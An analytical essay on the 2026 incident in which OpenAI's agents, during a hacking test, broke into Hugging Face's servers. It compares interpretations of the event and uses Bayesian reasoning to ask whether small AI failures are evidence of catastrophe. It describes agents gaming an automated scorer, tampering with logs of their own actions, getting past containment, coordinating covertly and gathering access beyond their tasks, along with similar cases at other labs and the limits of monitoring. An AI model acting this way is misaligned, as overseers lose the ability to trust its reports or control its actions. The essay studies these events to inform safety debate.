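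The order of events makes a stunt very unlikely. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, reported it to the police and published its findings before OpenAI had said anything. A staged attack would have required OpenAI to commit a crime against a business partner, or Hugging Face to make a false report. Alexander also points out that OpenAI paused training afterwards, an expensive step that a company would hardly take to support an invented story, though he promises to "eat crow" if the pause turns out to have had another purpose. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

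Klonick rejects the idea that OpenAI planned the breach but thinks the company used it to promote itself. Its apology presented a control failure as evidence of extraordinary power, and OpenAI then enrolled the victim in a programme that gives defenders access to its models. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that helps to sell an industry's grandest claims by accepting them. Platformer's columnist, who discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, doubts that any such benefit could outweigh the harm of OpenAI admitting that it cannot control its product. Both may be right, because OpenAI could have made the best of a breach it would much rather have avoided.

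### A reassuring result

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought in July that the takeaways were "more encouraging than people realize". In the newsletter's weekly summary by Thompson and Andrew Sharp, Sharp called the accident "arguably reassuring" about the fear that language models will not do what people intend. This is reassuring only if the agents were carrying out their instructions. Thompson did not think obedience made the agents safe. The developer Manton Reece (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "cold comfort" when bad actors have the models, and that the best defence is to give defenders powerful models too. Ordinary users would get a version with many guardrails, and security experts would get a stronger one.

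A month later, Thompson was less reassuring. In *Autonomy and Innovation*, published in Stratechery on August 24, he still held the preliminary view that the agents were doing what OpenAI had told them to do when they broke into another company, but he added that this was "arguably even scarier".

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more cautious case in *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He gives one reason to be more worried, which is that the incident came sooner and was more dramatic than expected. He also gives two reasons to be less worried. The Chinese AI model that Hugging Face used in its defence seemed to have performed well, and as far as anyone could tell nobody had been hurt. Cowen says the net effect is indeterminate, and complains that few people were paying attention to the two reassuring facts. On the lack of injuries, Alexander replies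 that the first instance of a growing danger is often mild. The Chinese model's performance is also less reassuring than it looks, because its documented job was to analyse the attack, and Hugging Face does not credit it with stopping anything.

Optimists kept their view after more details came out. On September 8, Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compared the test to crashing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, and argued that nobody should be shocked when the dummies do badly. OpenAI's later results support him. It ran the same kind of test with the instructions and control software that ChatGPT's customers get, and found that the tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100, although the measurement is OpenAI's own and covers one set of tasks. But the comparison with cars breaks down because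 engineers can remove the airbags when the car stays on a closed track, whereas OpenAI's test reached another company's servers.

### A case for open models

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a lesson about who should have access to AI. When his staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It helped them examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. In a comment that OpenAI (2026) included in its July statement, Delangue said AI safety "will be solved in the open, collaboratively". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), he also asked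 for $100 million of computing power for defenders and for the details of the hack.

The chipmaker Nvidia soon launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that promised to develop and share open security tools. Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort, launched while the US government was considering sanctions against Chinese models. Delangue has a commercial interest too, since his company benefits when open models succeed.

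An interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but some supporters overstated it. Alexander objects to posts, shared by Delangue, that credited GLM-5.2 with a "heroic stand". The model analysed the logs afterwards and did not identify the culprit. Hugging Face was more careful, recommending that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines and adding that this was no argument against safety measures on commercial models. OpenAI's programme for approved defenders would solve part of the same problem without releasing a model to everyone. Open models also help attackers, and Platformer points out that a company can suspend a criminal's account but cannot recall a model the criminal has downloaded. The episode is good evidence that defenders need access to strong models, but much weaker evidence that everyone does.

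| Reading | Key fact | Recommendation | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | Agents attacked an outside company without any person directing them to | A ban, a joint slowdown or much stronger safeguards, depending on the speaker | Stronger agents keep within their limits even when safeguards are off |
| Careless company | OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and poor monitoring | Incident reports, audits, security standards and liability | Similar intrusions happen at companies that took every reasonable precaution |
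| Publicity stunt | OpenAI sells the ability it confessed to | Disregard the company's account | Outsiders confirm the attack, and OpenAI loses more than it gains |
| Reassuring result | The agents pursued the task they had, and the damage was small | Keep developing, and equip defenders | The agents broke their instructions, or a similar event does serious damage |
| Case for open models | Commercial models refused to help the victim, and an open one did the work | Give defenders open models and computing power | Approved access to closed models works as well, or open ones help attackers more |

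### Did the agents go rogue?

Part of the argument was about the word "rogue". On July 22 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle carried a report by Fatimah (2026) titled *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI had not used the word in its statement the day before, which described models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, objected to the word in an interview with Live Science, which Häggström quotes. He said the models "didn't develop their own agenda". People had designed a test that rewarded reaching an objective, had relaxed the usual controls and had underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, similarly told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the system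 had followed its goal in an unexpected way without deviating from it. He said researchers worry more about a model that only pretends to share its users' goal.

Häggström accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but thinks the conclusion is deeply misleading. In the best-known thought experiment about dangerous AI, a machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole world into paperclips, killing everyone, without ever changing its goal. By Buckley's standard, this machine would not have gone rogue either. People can define "rogue" that way, but then they can't use "it didn't go rogue" to mean that there is nothing to fear.

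Häggström is right that an AI's lack of its own agenda is no comfort, since the paperclip story shows that an AI can be dangerous without one. But the story doesn't show that OpenAI's agents were close to being that dangerous. Alexander cites a stricter definition from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who says a truly rogue AI is one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July agents don't meet that definition, because OpenAI could still identify the model and restrict access to it once it knew what had happened.

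In September *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, by the columnist Parmy Olson, extended the complaint to a wider set of words. She criticised an essay by Patel that described the agents as a civilisation with a conspiracy, sacrifices and deaths. Olson says that such words make readers imagine motives nobody has established, and that they draw attention away from the company. She argues that a scientist could describe a virus just as dramatically without anybody supposing that the virus feels loyalty. Patel answers that some behaviour is hard to understand without the language of intention and collaboration.

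Olson is right that words like "conspiracy" suggest an inner life for which there is no evidence, but most of Häggström's worries don't depend on those words. The agents shared information, divided up work and changed their approach after reading about how the test was scored. A virus does none of this by reading. Olson concludes that "the danger is real, but the failures were human," and few of the people she criticises would deny either claim.

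### The August reports

In July most commentators, including OpenAI, believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Two accounts published on August 26 changed this view. One was by OpenAI, and the other was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the three wrote after a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their independence was limited because OpenAI supplied the records and chose the period the records covered, July 7 to 13. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

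Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat for producing answers that worked throughout the ExploitGym test, and then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it. As part of this, they tried to tamper with logs of their own actions. The investigators told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This effort was useless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not carry out the check they were trying to get past.

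This counts against the view that the agents were simply obedient. According to Patel, their instructions clearly told them to use only the weakness they had been given, and warned that they would fail otherwise. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact wording, so outsiders cannot settle how clear it was. But a system that tries to hide how it got an answer is doing more than taking an odd route to a permitted goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark in July that the incident showed no sign of an attempt to mislead users also needs correcting, because the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and tried to change logs that a person might have read.

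Some agents also drifted from their own tasks. OpenAI found that they began gathering access and information that might help the group, and one wrote that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. Buckley's claim that the agents formed no agenda of their own is therefore roughly right about the start of the incident but less certain about the end. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Platformer reports that a few considered alerting humans, but none did. Some agents therefore had something like ethical limits, but these were too weak to stop the group.

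The number of agents involved can make the problem look larger or smaller than it was. Patel says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on July 7, so the 1,200 that used the message board were a small minority. We don't know how many of the others would have joined if they had found it. The trouble was also concentrated in the hardest tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. This suggests that the agents have a specific fault, which is that they don't stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training models to report such tasks or give up safely.

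The August accounts strengthened the case that OpenAI had been careless. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The people who led the response to a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these observations were, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may somewhat overstate what the software would have caught at the time, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then and knew what to look for when it reviewed the records.

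OpenAI's findings gave less support to Newport's calmer conclusion that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the computers around a task and forbidden messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, and a stronger barrier would not remove the tendency to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The engineer Vivek Haldar read the same findings and, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, still called the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

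### Similar cases at other companies

Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* recounts how other labs soon reported similar incidents, suggesting that OpenAI had not been uniquely careless and that the rest of the industry might have something to learn. The week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed three earlier incidents in which its Claude models had attacked other organisations' systems, the first in April. A few days later, Meta reported a similar attack by one of its models. Then the AI Security Institute, a British government body, said that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had unexpectedly attacked a real target during the institute's safety tests. Anthropic later added a fourth case, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

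At both companies a model kept attacking when it had reason to stop, but human error played a more direct part at Anthropic. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, worked their way past restrictions that were in place. Anthropic's staff concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The staff found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

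After these disclosures, it is no longer credible that the accident was a publicity stunt, because that explanation would have to apply to several competing companies and a government institute. Carelessness is still a possible explanation, though at more than one company, since companies can share bad habits. Zvi notes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases both happened during hacking tests with lowered safeguards. This also makes them weaker evidence about ordinary use, where safeguards are normally on and few people ask for an attack.

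The warning-shot and careless-company readings are compatible, although their supporters often argue as if they were rivals. Carelessness can explain why an intrusion happened in a particular test, and the training results help explain why the agents were inclined to attempt one. Klonick grants that the safety community can plausibly claim vindication, and Platformer's columnist argues that companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them. Delangue's point about defenders also fits both readings. The reassuring reading fits them only if it is reduced to the claim that the damage was small and ordinary safeguards help a great deal.

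The remaining disagreement is over what to do. Klonick's audits and liability rules would make sense whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe, and someone who wants a slowdown could support them too. Such measures would be enough if companies can improve containment and training as fast as agents get better at evading them. Haldar's systems approach gives some reason to try. The researchers in Axios' report doubt that security controls alone will be enough, and Alexander wants the companies to use a slowdown to gain time for whatever else is needed.

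## When is an ordinary failure evidence of a coming catastrophe?

People who call the Hugging Face intrusion a warning shot are inferring from a small event that a catastrophe is coming. Whether they should depends on how probable the intrusion was if a catastrophe is coming and how probable it was if one isn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the intrusion isn't evidence either way. A higher ratio is a reason to worry more, and a lower one is a reason to worry less.

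Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems much stronger than today's will escape human control. Out of 1,000 possible futures, that means an escape in 100. Suppose also that in 90 percent of futures, with or without an escape, some lawyer files a brief containing court cases that a chatbot made up. The rate is the same in both because today's chatbots write plausible text whether or not anyone can control their successors. Such a brief then appears in 90 futures with an escape and 810 without. The chance of an escape given such a brief is therefore 90 in 900, which is still 10 percent.

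Now suppose an agent attacks an outside company against its instructions. Perhaps that happens in 40 percent of the futures where stronger systems escape, and in 20 percent of the others. If 100 of 1,000 possible futures include an escape, the attack happens in 40 of those and in 180 of the other 900. Seeing the attack therefore raises the chance of an escape from 10 percent to 40 in 220, or about 18 percent. The calculation is quicker with odds. Ten percent is odds of 1 to 9, and the attack is twice as likely if an escape is coming, so the odds double to 2 to 9, which is again about 18 percent.

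The same ratio would move someone who started at 1 percent to 2 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent to 67 percent. They can agree on how strong the evidence is and still want opposite policies. To move the sceptic from 1 percent to 50 percent, an incident would have to be 99 times as likely if an escape is coming as if one is not, and it is hard to think of a small accident that comes close.

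The circumstances matter as much as the event. If the developer had switched off the agent's safeguards, an attack was more likely whether or not stronger systems stay under control. Suppose the chance of an attack is now 60 percent if they escape control and 50 percent if they don't. The ratio drops to 1.2, and the estimated probability that they will escape control rises only from 10 to 12 percent.

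Nobody can look up these probabilities, because nobody can rerun 2026 many times, but estimating them can show where two people disagree. Someone who thinks the Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence of a coming catastrophe has to explain why it would have been unlikely in a world where AI stays controllable. A good reply is that a careless company switched off the safeguards, which could happen in that world too.

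People also need to say what the event is supposed to be evidence for. Astral Codex Ten reproduces the reason Shlegeris, the safety researcher, gave for his warning against overclaiming. Some of his acquaintances had said the intrusion showed that present methods of alignment training do not work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any such training. Alexander notes that this was a guess, because OpenAI had said only that it removed the filters that block risky hacking. If Shlegeris was right, the intrusion did not test those training methods. It could still be evidence that capable agents behave badly by default, which is a different and less alarming claim.

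### What connects a small failure to a large one

The ratio can be well above 1 only if the small failure and the catastrophe share a cause. One of several causes of the PocketOS deletion was that the cloud provider kept backups on the same volume as the data. Moving the backups would have saved the company, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence, and their location isn't evidence of what a superintelligence would do. The agent's disregard of its written rules could be evidence, because a more powerful agent might disregard more important rules.

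An ordinary failure that shares a cause with a feared catastrophe is evidence of it only if that cause persists as systems improve. Some failures come from a lack of ability, such as misreading a question, and become less common as models get better. Others come from ability used for the wrong goal, as when an agent pursuing a high score finds a way to get one without doing the task. Greater ability does not fix this and may make it worse, because a better agent can find more ways to cheat. Doomers mainly worry about this second kind of failure, while accelerationists who expect progress to fix things are usually thinking of the first.

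People also have to learn something new from the event for it to count as evidence. Alexander makes this point against his own side in Astral Codex Ten, granting that the intrusion in some sense followed from two "priced-in facts": AI systems had been cheating on tests for years, and they had recently become as good at hacking as the best people. Anyone who had already taken both facts into account should have changed their views less than someone new to them. He later wrote that he found it hard to imagine the outlook of people who changed their minds over the incident.

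The same rule prevents people from counting one discovery several times. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, Meta and Google reported that their models had also broken into real systems. Someone who started at 10 percent and treated the four companies' cases as independent, each with a ratio of 2, would end at 64 percent. But once we know that OpenAI's agents will do this in a hacking test, it is much less surprising that other companies' agents, trained in similar ways, will do it too. If each later case has a ratio of 1.1, the same person ends at 23 percent. The later cases are better evidence on the narrower question of whether the problem is specific to OpenAI, because they make it hard to blame everything on that company.

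### Three incidents compared

By these standards, an invented legal citation is worth almost nothing as evidence of a coming catastrophe. The model produced a likely-looking case name, and a lawyer failed to check it. Nothing in that resembles an AI resisting control, and after hundreds of such filings, another adds little evidence. It is fair to say that developers train models for plausible output and get only that, and someone could argue that invented citations are a symptom of this deeper problem. But courts would see invented cases whether or not the problem is fatal in stronger systems.

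A deleted database is slightly stronger evidence. The agent was acting in the world and broke explicit rules, so the cause may persist. But poor permissions were enough to turn a mistake into a disaster for the company, and PocketOS was the second well-known case, after Replit. A reasonable person might have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe slightly after Replit in 2025 and hardly at all after PocketOS in 2026.

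The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest of the three, though people disagree about which cause it shares with a catastrophe. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Marcus was somewhat reassured that the system had set itself no high-level goals and was only trying to cheat on a test, but he still expected more such incidents. Häggström's paperclip example illustrates that this is reassuring only about catastrophes that start with goals a machine sets itself.

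The August findings also weaken that reassurance. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reported that agents often wanted to help their "peers" or make the group more capable when this did not particularly benefit their own task. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes her in the newsletter *Import AI 471* as saying that the incident was far more severe than she expected and felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover. Cotra was already worried about AI and had spent years thinking about it, so her reaction shows that even she had not fully anticipated such an event. Her percentage describes how much the incident resembled a takeover, not how probable a takeover is.

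Two rival explanations lower the ratio. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped and hacked most networks if someone had built it the right tools. He was surprised instead by how weak OpenAI's barriers were. If he is right, the intrusion is poor evidence of a dangerous new ability, though the danger may have existed for a year before anybody noticed.

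The other explanation is bad test design. David Spies, whose account appears in the same Astral Codex Ten post, examined ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. Each task gave the agent a known weakness and asked it to use that weakness to break into a system. The systems had other weaknesses too, which the designers didn't remove. They had a language model judge afterwards whether the agent had used the intended one. An agent that found two ways in might not know which one would pass, so it could either guess or look for the answer key. If only the test is flawed, the problem looks temporary, because a test is easy to replace. But Alexander worries that the exercises companies use to train agents have the same flaw. If so, agents are repeatedly learning that cheating works better than honest work, and the problem will last until the companies fix their exercises.

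### Do these failures shrink as models improve?

The best-known argument that they shrink comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, they observe that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI did this without a grand theory of alignment. It released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version, as engineers had done with cars and planes.

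The trend is real, but it mixes the two sorts of failure. GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction because it barely understood one, so much of the improvement has been in understanding. The trend is therefore weaker evidence about a model that understands an instruction perfectly but has been rewarded for getting round it.

Even simple errors have not fallen steadily. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its new o3 model gave false answers to 33 percent of a set of questions about people, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims as well as more false ones. Other weaknesses have eased. The security writer Schneier (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 was better at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI reads.

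Deception is harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that special training cut o3's rate of covert actions in their tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The training also made the models more likely to remark that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

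OpenAI's findings about its agents are also mixed. The agents probed the surrounding computers more as training went on, but ordinary instructions and control software greatly reduced attacks. To find out which effect is stronger, someone would have to give successive models the same tasks, permissions and safeguards and see whether the rate of attacks rises. Comparing a chatbot from 2023 with a group of agents from 2026 that had its filters removed can't show which effect is stronger.

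*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how this uncertainty divides two professions. Many people in AI safety expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents learn to reason covertly. Security specialists mostly attribute them to companies skipping basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but that control will not keep working unless companies invest in better methods. If they are right, whether failures grow or shrink depends on how much companies spend on control, and an incident is partly evidence about the companies.

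### Does mild damage reassure?

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo (2026) asks whether people should be more scared because an AI acted out the doomers' fears, or feel safer because they are still alive. In a post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen took the lack of harm as a reason to worry less.

Alexander answered with three comparisons. A doctor says you have early cancer, and the first symptom you notice is a mild cough. People warn of an attack on Pearl Harbor, and the first bomb lands on an empty part of a ship. People warn of a hurricane, and the first cloud brings light rain. It would be foolish to relax in any of these cases. Cancers and hurricanes start weak and get stronger. In the bombing, many more bombs are coming, and most of the ship is occupied. Alexander thinks both patterns could apply to AI, since models keep improving and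 companies run them constantly. He argues that once we know AI systems will hack people, we can judge how bad that is from what we already know about hacking, rather than from a single lucky example.

Cowen is nevertheless right about the direction. A serious first accident is at least a little more likely if the danger is great than if it is small, so a harmless one is some evidence that the danger is small. Suppose that the first accident would almost always be mild if AI is controllable, and would be mild 95 percent of the time if it isn't. The ratio for mildness is then about 0.95, which brings our imaginary person down from 18 percent to 17 percent. Alexander can accept that without changing his view. For the mildness to cancel the bad news and return the person to 10 percent, the ratio would have to be 0.5, so half of all first accidents would have to be serious if AI isn't controllable.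 Hardly anyone who fears AI expected that, since most of them expected early agents to be clumsy.

Cowen didn't say how much each fact should count, so his conclusion that the net effect is indeterminate follows logically. But he stopped before the useful step of weighing them. The two reassuring facts are much weaker evidence than the alarming one unless someone can show that a dangerous AI would probably have done more damage at its first attempt.

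Alexander's comparisons also have a weakness, because each begins after an expert has identified the danger. The doctor has already diagnosed cancer, and we know from thousands of patients how it progresses. Without a diagnosis, a mild cough is usually a cold. Alexander is clearly right that AI agents will hack again and that hacking can do serious damage, because we have plenty of experience to draw on. But we have no experience of hacking agents growing into agents that overthrow humanity, and the mildness of the first case is little evidence either way.

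### Do doomers count everything as confirmation?

If an incident is evidence of danger, then going without one must be evidence of safety. In the example above, an attack had a 40 percent chance of happening if stronger systems will escape and a 20 percent chance if they won't. The chances of no attack are 60 and 80 percent, so a period without one should lower the probability that stronger systems will escape from 10 percent to a little under 8. Anyone who worries more after an attack but no less after a year without one has made a mistake.

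Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* applies this rule to an argument made by Earl Warren, then California's attorney general. Warren argued in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign. Yudkowsky objected that if sabotage would have raised Warren's suspicion, its absence could not raise it too.

Critics say that Yudkowsky and Soares count AI's bad behaviour as evidence for their theory but discount its good behaviour. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never trained it for, and that hardly anyone catches it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because developers repeatedly train models to seem friendly. Yet they cite six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in a laboratory test and Grok's antisemitic outbursts, as what their theory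 predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six look human, since people also commit blackmail and express antisemitic views. They compare the theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings in cookies plans to poison the office, which is possible but not worth believing without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to part of this. A system's friendly manner is weak evidence of what is going on inside it if training would have produced that manner regardless. We trust a colleague who brings in cookies because we have met thousands of colleagues, and very few were poisoners. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. When a model misbehaves despite its training, that can be stronger evidence than good behaviour the training was bound to produce, so it is reasonable to react more to the misbehaviour.

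Good behaviour deserves some weight as evidence, and the critics are largely right about the six examples. An observation doesn't favour a theory over a rival that predicts it equally well, and a machine trained on human writing was always likely to copy human vices. But the critics also wrote in their November 2025 essay that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, and one of their two examples was reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward by cheating. Eight months later, agents trying to cheat on a test broke into Hugging Face. The kind of evidence the critics prefer, taken from real systems, now gives more reason for concern than it did when they wrote, though it doesn't vindicate the prediction that everyone will die.

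The argument over what a lack of alarm shows often goes back to Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only 38 percent of groups of three did. He argued that a fire alarm works mainly because everyone who hears it knows it is now acceptable to leave. He thought no event would do this for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There might be warning signs, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

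This is a claim about how people respond to evidence, and treating it as evidence of danger is a misuse, because the lack of an alarm does not show that there is a fire. Yudkowsky can fairly say that waiting for agreement is a bad plan if agreement will never come. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people often act on a danger without one decisive signal, as evidence accumulates and they talk to each other. The reaction to Hugging Face gives Grace some support. Kapoor and Narayanan call the public response to its relatively small harms "fierce". Alexander also found some hope in it, because even people who ignore a problem until it happens may still get a few chances to act.

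He adds that these chances will run out, since a real superintelligence would understand the value of a warning and try not to give one. Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra wrote about the investigation, similarly says that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". The critics' charge is most serious here, because if more intrusions mean that AI is dangerous and an end to intrusions means that AI has learned to hide, no outcome can count against the theory.

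The solution is to say beforehand when finding no failures would count as evidence of safety. Agents in 2026 were bad at hiding what they had done, so if companies ran thousands of similar tests with good monitoring and found nothing, that ought to reassure Cotra. It ought not to reassure anyone if the systems were clever enough to deceive their monitors. Much therefore depends on keeping the monitors useful. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, praised OpenAI for not training its models against a detector that reads their written reasoning, because the models might learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. A company that did train its models that way would see alarming reasoning less often, but could conclude almost nothing from the decline.

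People who want a legal limit on AI face a practical version of the same demand, because they have to say when the limit could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight areas of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreement and found no treaty with specific criteria for ending once it had achieved its purpose. For AI, one proposal would relax the limit once experts agree that methods of aligning a superintelligence work. Another would require mathematical guarantees of safety. Finke warns that companies would put great effort into meeting whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not AI had become safe, while others might try to keep the limit after it was no longer needed. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. That is politically sensible, but states would be signing before anyone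 had said what evidence would satisfy them. Some supporters of a ban think that certain kinds of AI should never exist, so no safety result would change their minds.

### Which incident would change an accelerationist's mind?

Some arguments for speed are equally hard to test. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, so he allows for no accident that would justify slowing down. Verdon doesn't mention accidents in his argument from thermodynamics, and even a thousand hacked companies would not be evidence against his claim that the universe favours intelligence that captures more energy.

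In the subtler version, every accident counts as proof that the system works. Someone who reasons this way takes small damage as evidence that AI is not very dangerous, and larger damage that people repair as evidence that society is learning by doing. They can go on like this until an accident is too big to repair, when it would be too late for a change of mind to help.

The economist Joshua Gans tried to avoid this trap. He had been an optimist about AI, more or less in Andreessen's camp, and had argued that society should not stop development because of scenarios about paperclips, but should wait for evidence of harm and then act. In *It's worse*, published four days after the August reports, Gans (2026) says that the evidence has come much faster than he imagined, and that someone who asked others to wait for it has a duty to change his mind when it arrives. He also thinks there are no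 good options left. That is a problem for his original policy, because waiting for evidence makes sense only if there is still something useful to do when it appears.

Another optimist's views changed less. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the intrusion a very serious breach and gives it as the reason for signing the public statement "We Must Act Now". The post describes the incident as "error-correcting", because people detected, contained and disclosed it, and still prefers learning by doing. But it notes that Hugging Face bore the harm from OpenAI's experiment. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and even strong believers in markets accept that it can justify rules. The writer also asks what would happen if a model escaped from a less secure laboratory in China, where nobody could count on disclosure.

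Kapoor and Narayanan, who belong to neither camp, admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still building and testing a model. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. But they think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, because the public found out about badly behaved agents while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done.

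Catching the first agents is only weak evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view over Cotra's, because she would also have expected those agents to be clumsy and easy to catch. The two views differ about what happens later. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, more capable agents should keep revealing themselves in small incidents before any of them can cause a large one. A disastrous attack by a system with a clean record would count heavily against their view.

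An accelerationist could easily make a similar commitment by naming failures that would change their mind. The intrusion happened in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so the obvious one to name is an attack by an ordinary commercial product that has its safeguards on and is doing work unrelated to hacking. Another is a failure that keeps returning in stronger models after developers say they have fixed it. Either would be much harder to explain by carelessness than the intrusion was. An accelerationist who would dismiss both is basing their view on something other than the evidence of accidents.

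### Accidents that leave no survivors

No accident database can include human extinction caused by AI, because nobody would be left to record it. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer about such risks from our own survival. A simpler difficulty with AI is that nobody has yet built a system able to kill everyone. Surviving GPT-5 therefore doesn't test whether we would survive superintelligence, just as years of safe fireworks don't test whether an atomic bomb is safe.

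Even a long series of real tests would prove less than it seems to. Suppose companies release a dangerous type of system 10,000 times without a disaster, and the true risk is 1 in 10,000 each time. The chance of such a clean record is 37 percent, yet the next 10,000 releases would carry a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. Society learns from ordinary accidents that a risk was too high, but it would not get the chance to learn from this kind of disaster.

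People therefore look to smaller accidents for information about the large one, and safety engineers have argued for decades about whether that inference is sound. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that became famous as Heinrich's triangle. He wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers took this to mean that reducing the small accidents would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

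Doomers and accelerationists both rely on a version of Heinrich's triangle, in which serious accidents become more common as minor ones do. Doomers point to a rising number of incidents as a sign that a catastrophe is near, and accelerationists say that fixing everyday faults will make the technology safe. But Heinrich was writing about accidents of the same kind, and his ratio does not apply across different kinds. The safety consultant Fred Manuele, who reviewed his work in 2011, found that nobody could check the figures against the original files. Manuele also cited American insurance data in which claims for small injuries had fallen much faster than claims for expensive ones.

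In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken improving injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Those rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, which a company can prevent with handrails and good boots without making it any less likely that a tower of flammable liquid will overfill. The number of citations that AI invents could mislead people in the same way, because it could rise or fall without any change in the risk of a catastrophe.

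Refinery engineers get better information about explosion risk from events that can lead to an explosion, such as an overfilled vessel or a stuck relief valve, even when nobody is hurt. The closest equivalents in AI are attempts to get out of a test environment, alter logs or deceive a grader. Many of these happen inside laboratories and do no damage, so public incident databases usually leave them out.

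## Why can the same accident strengthen both sides?

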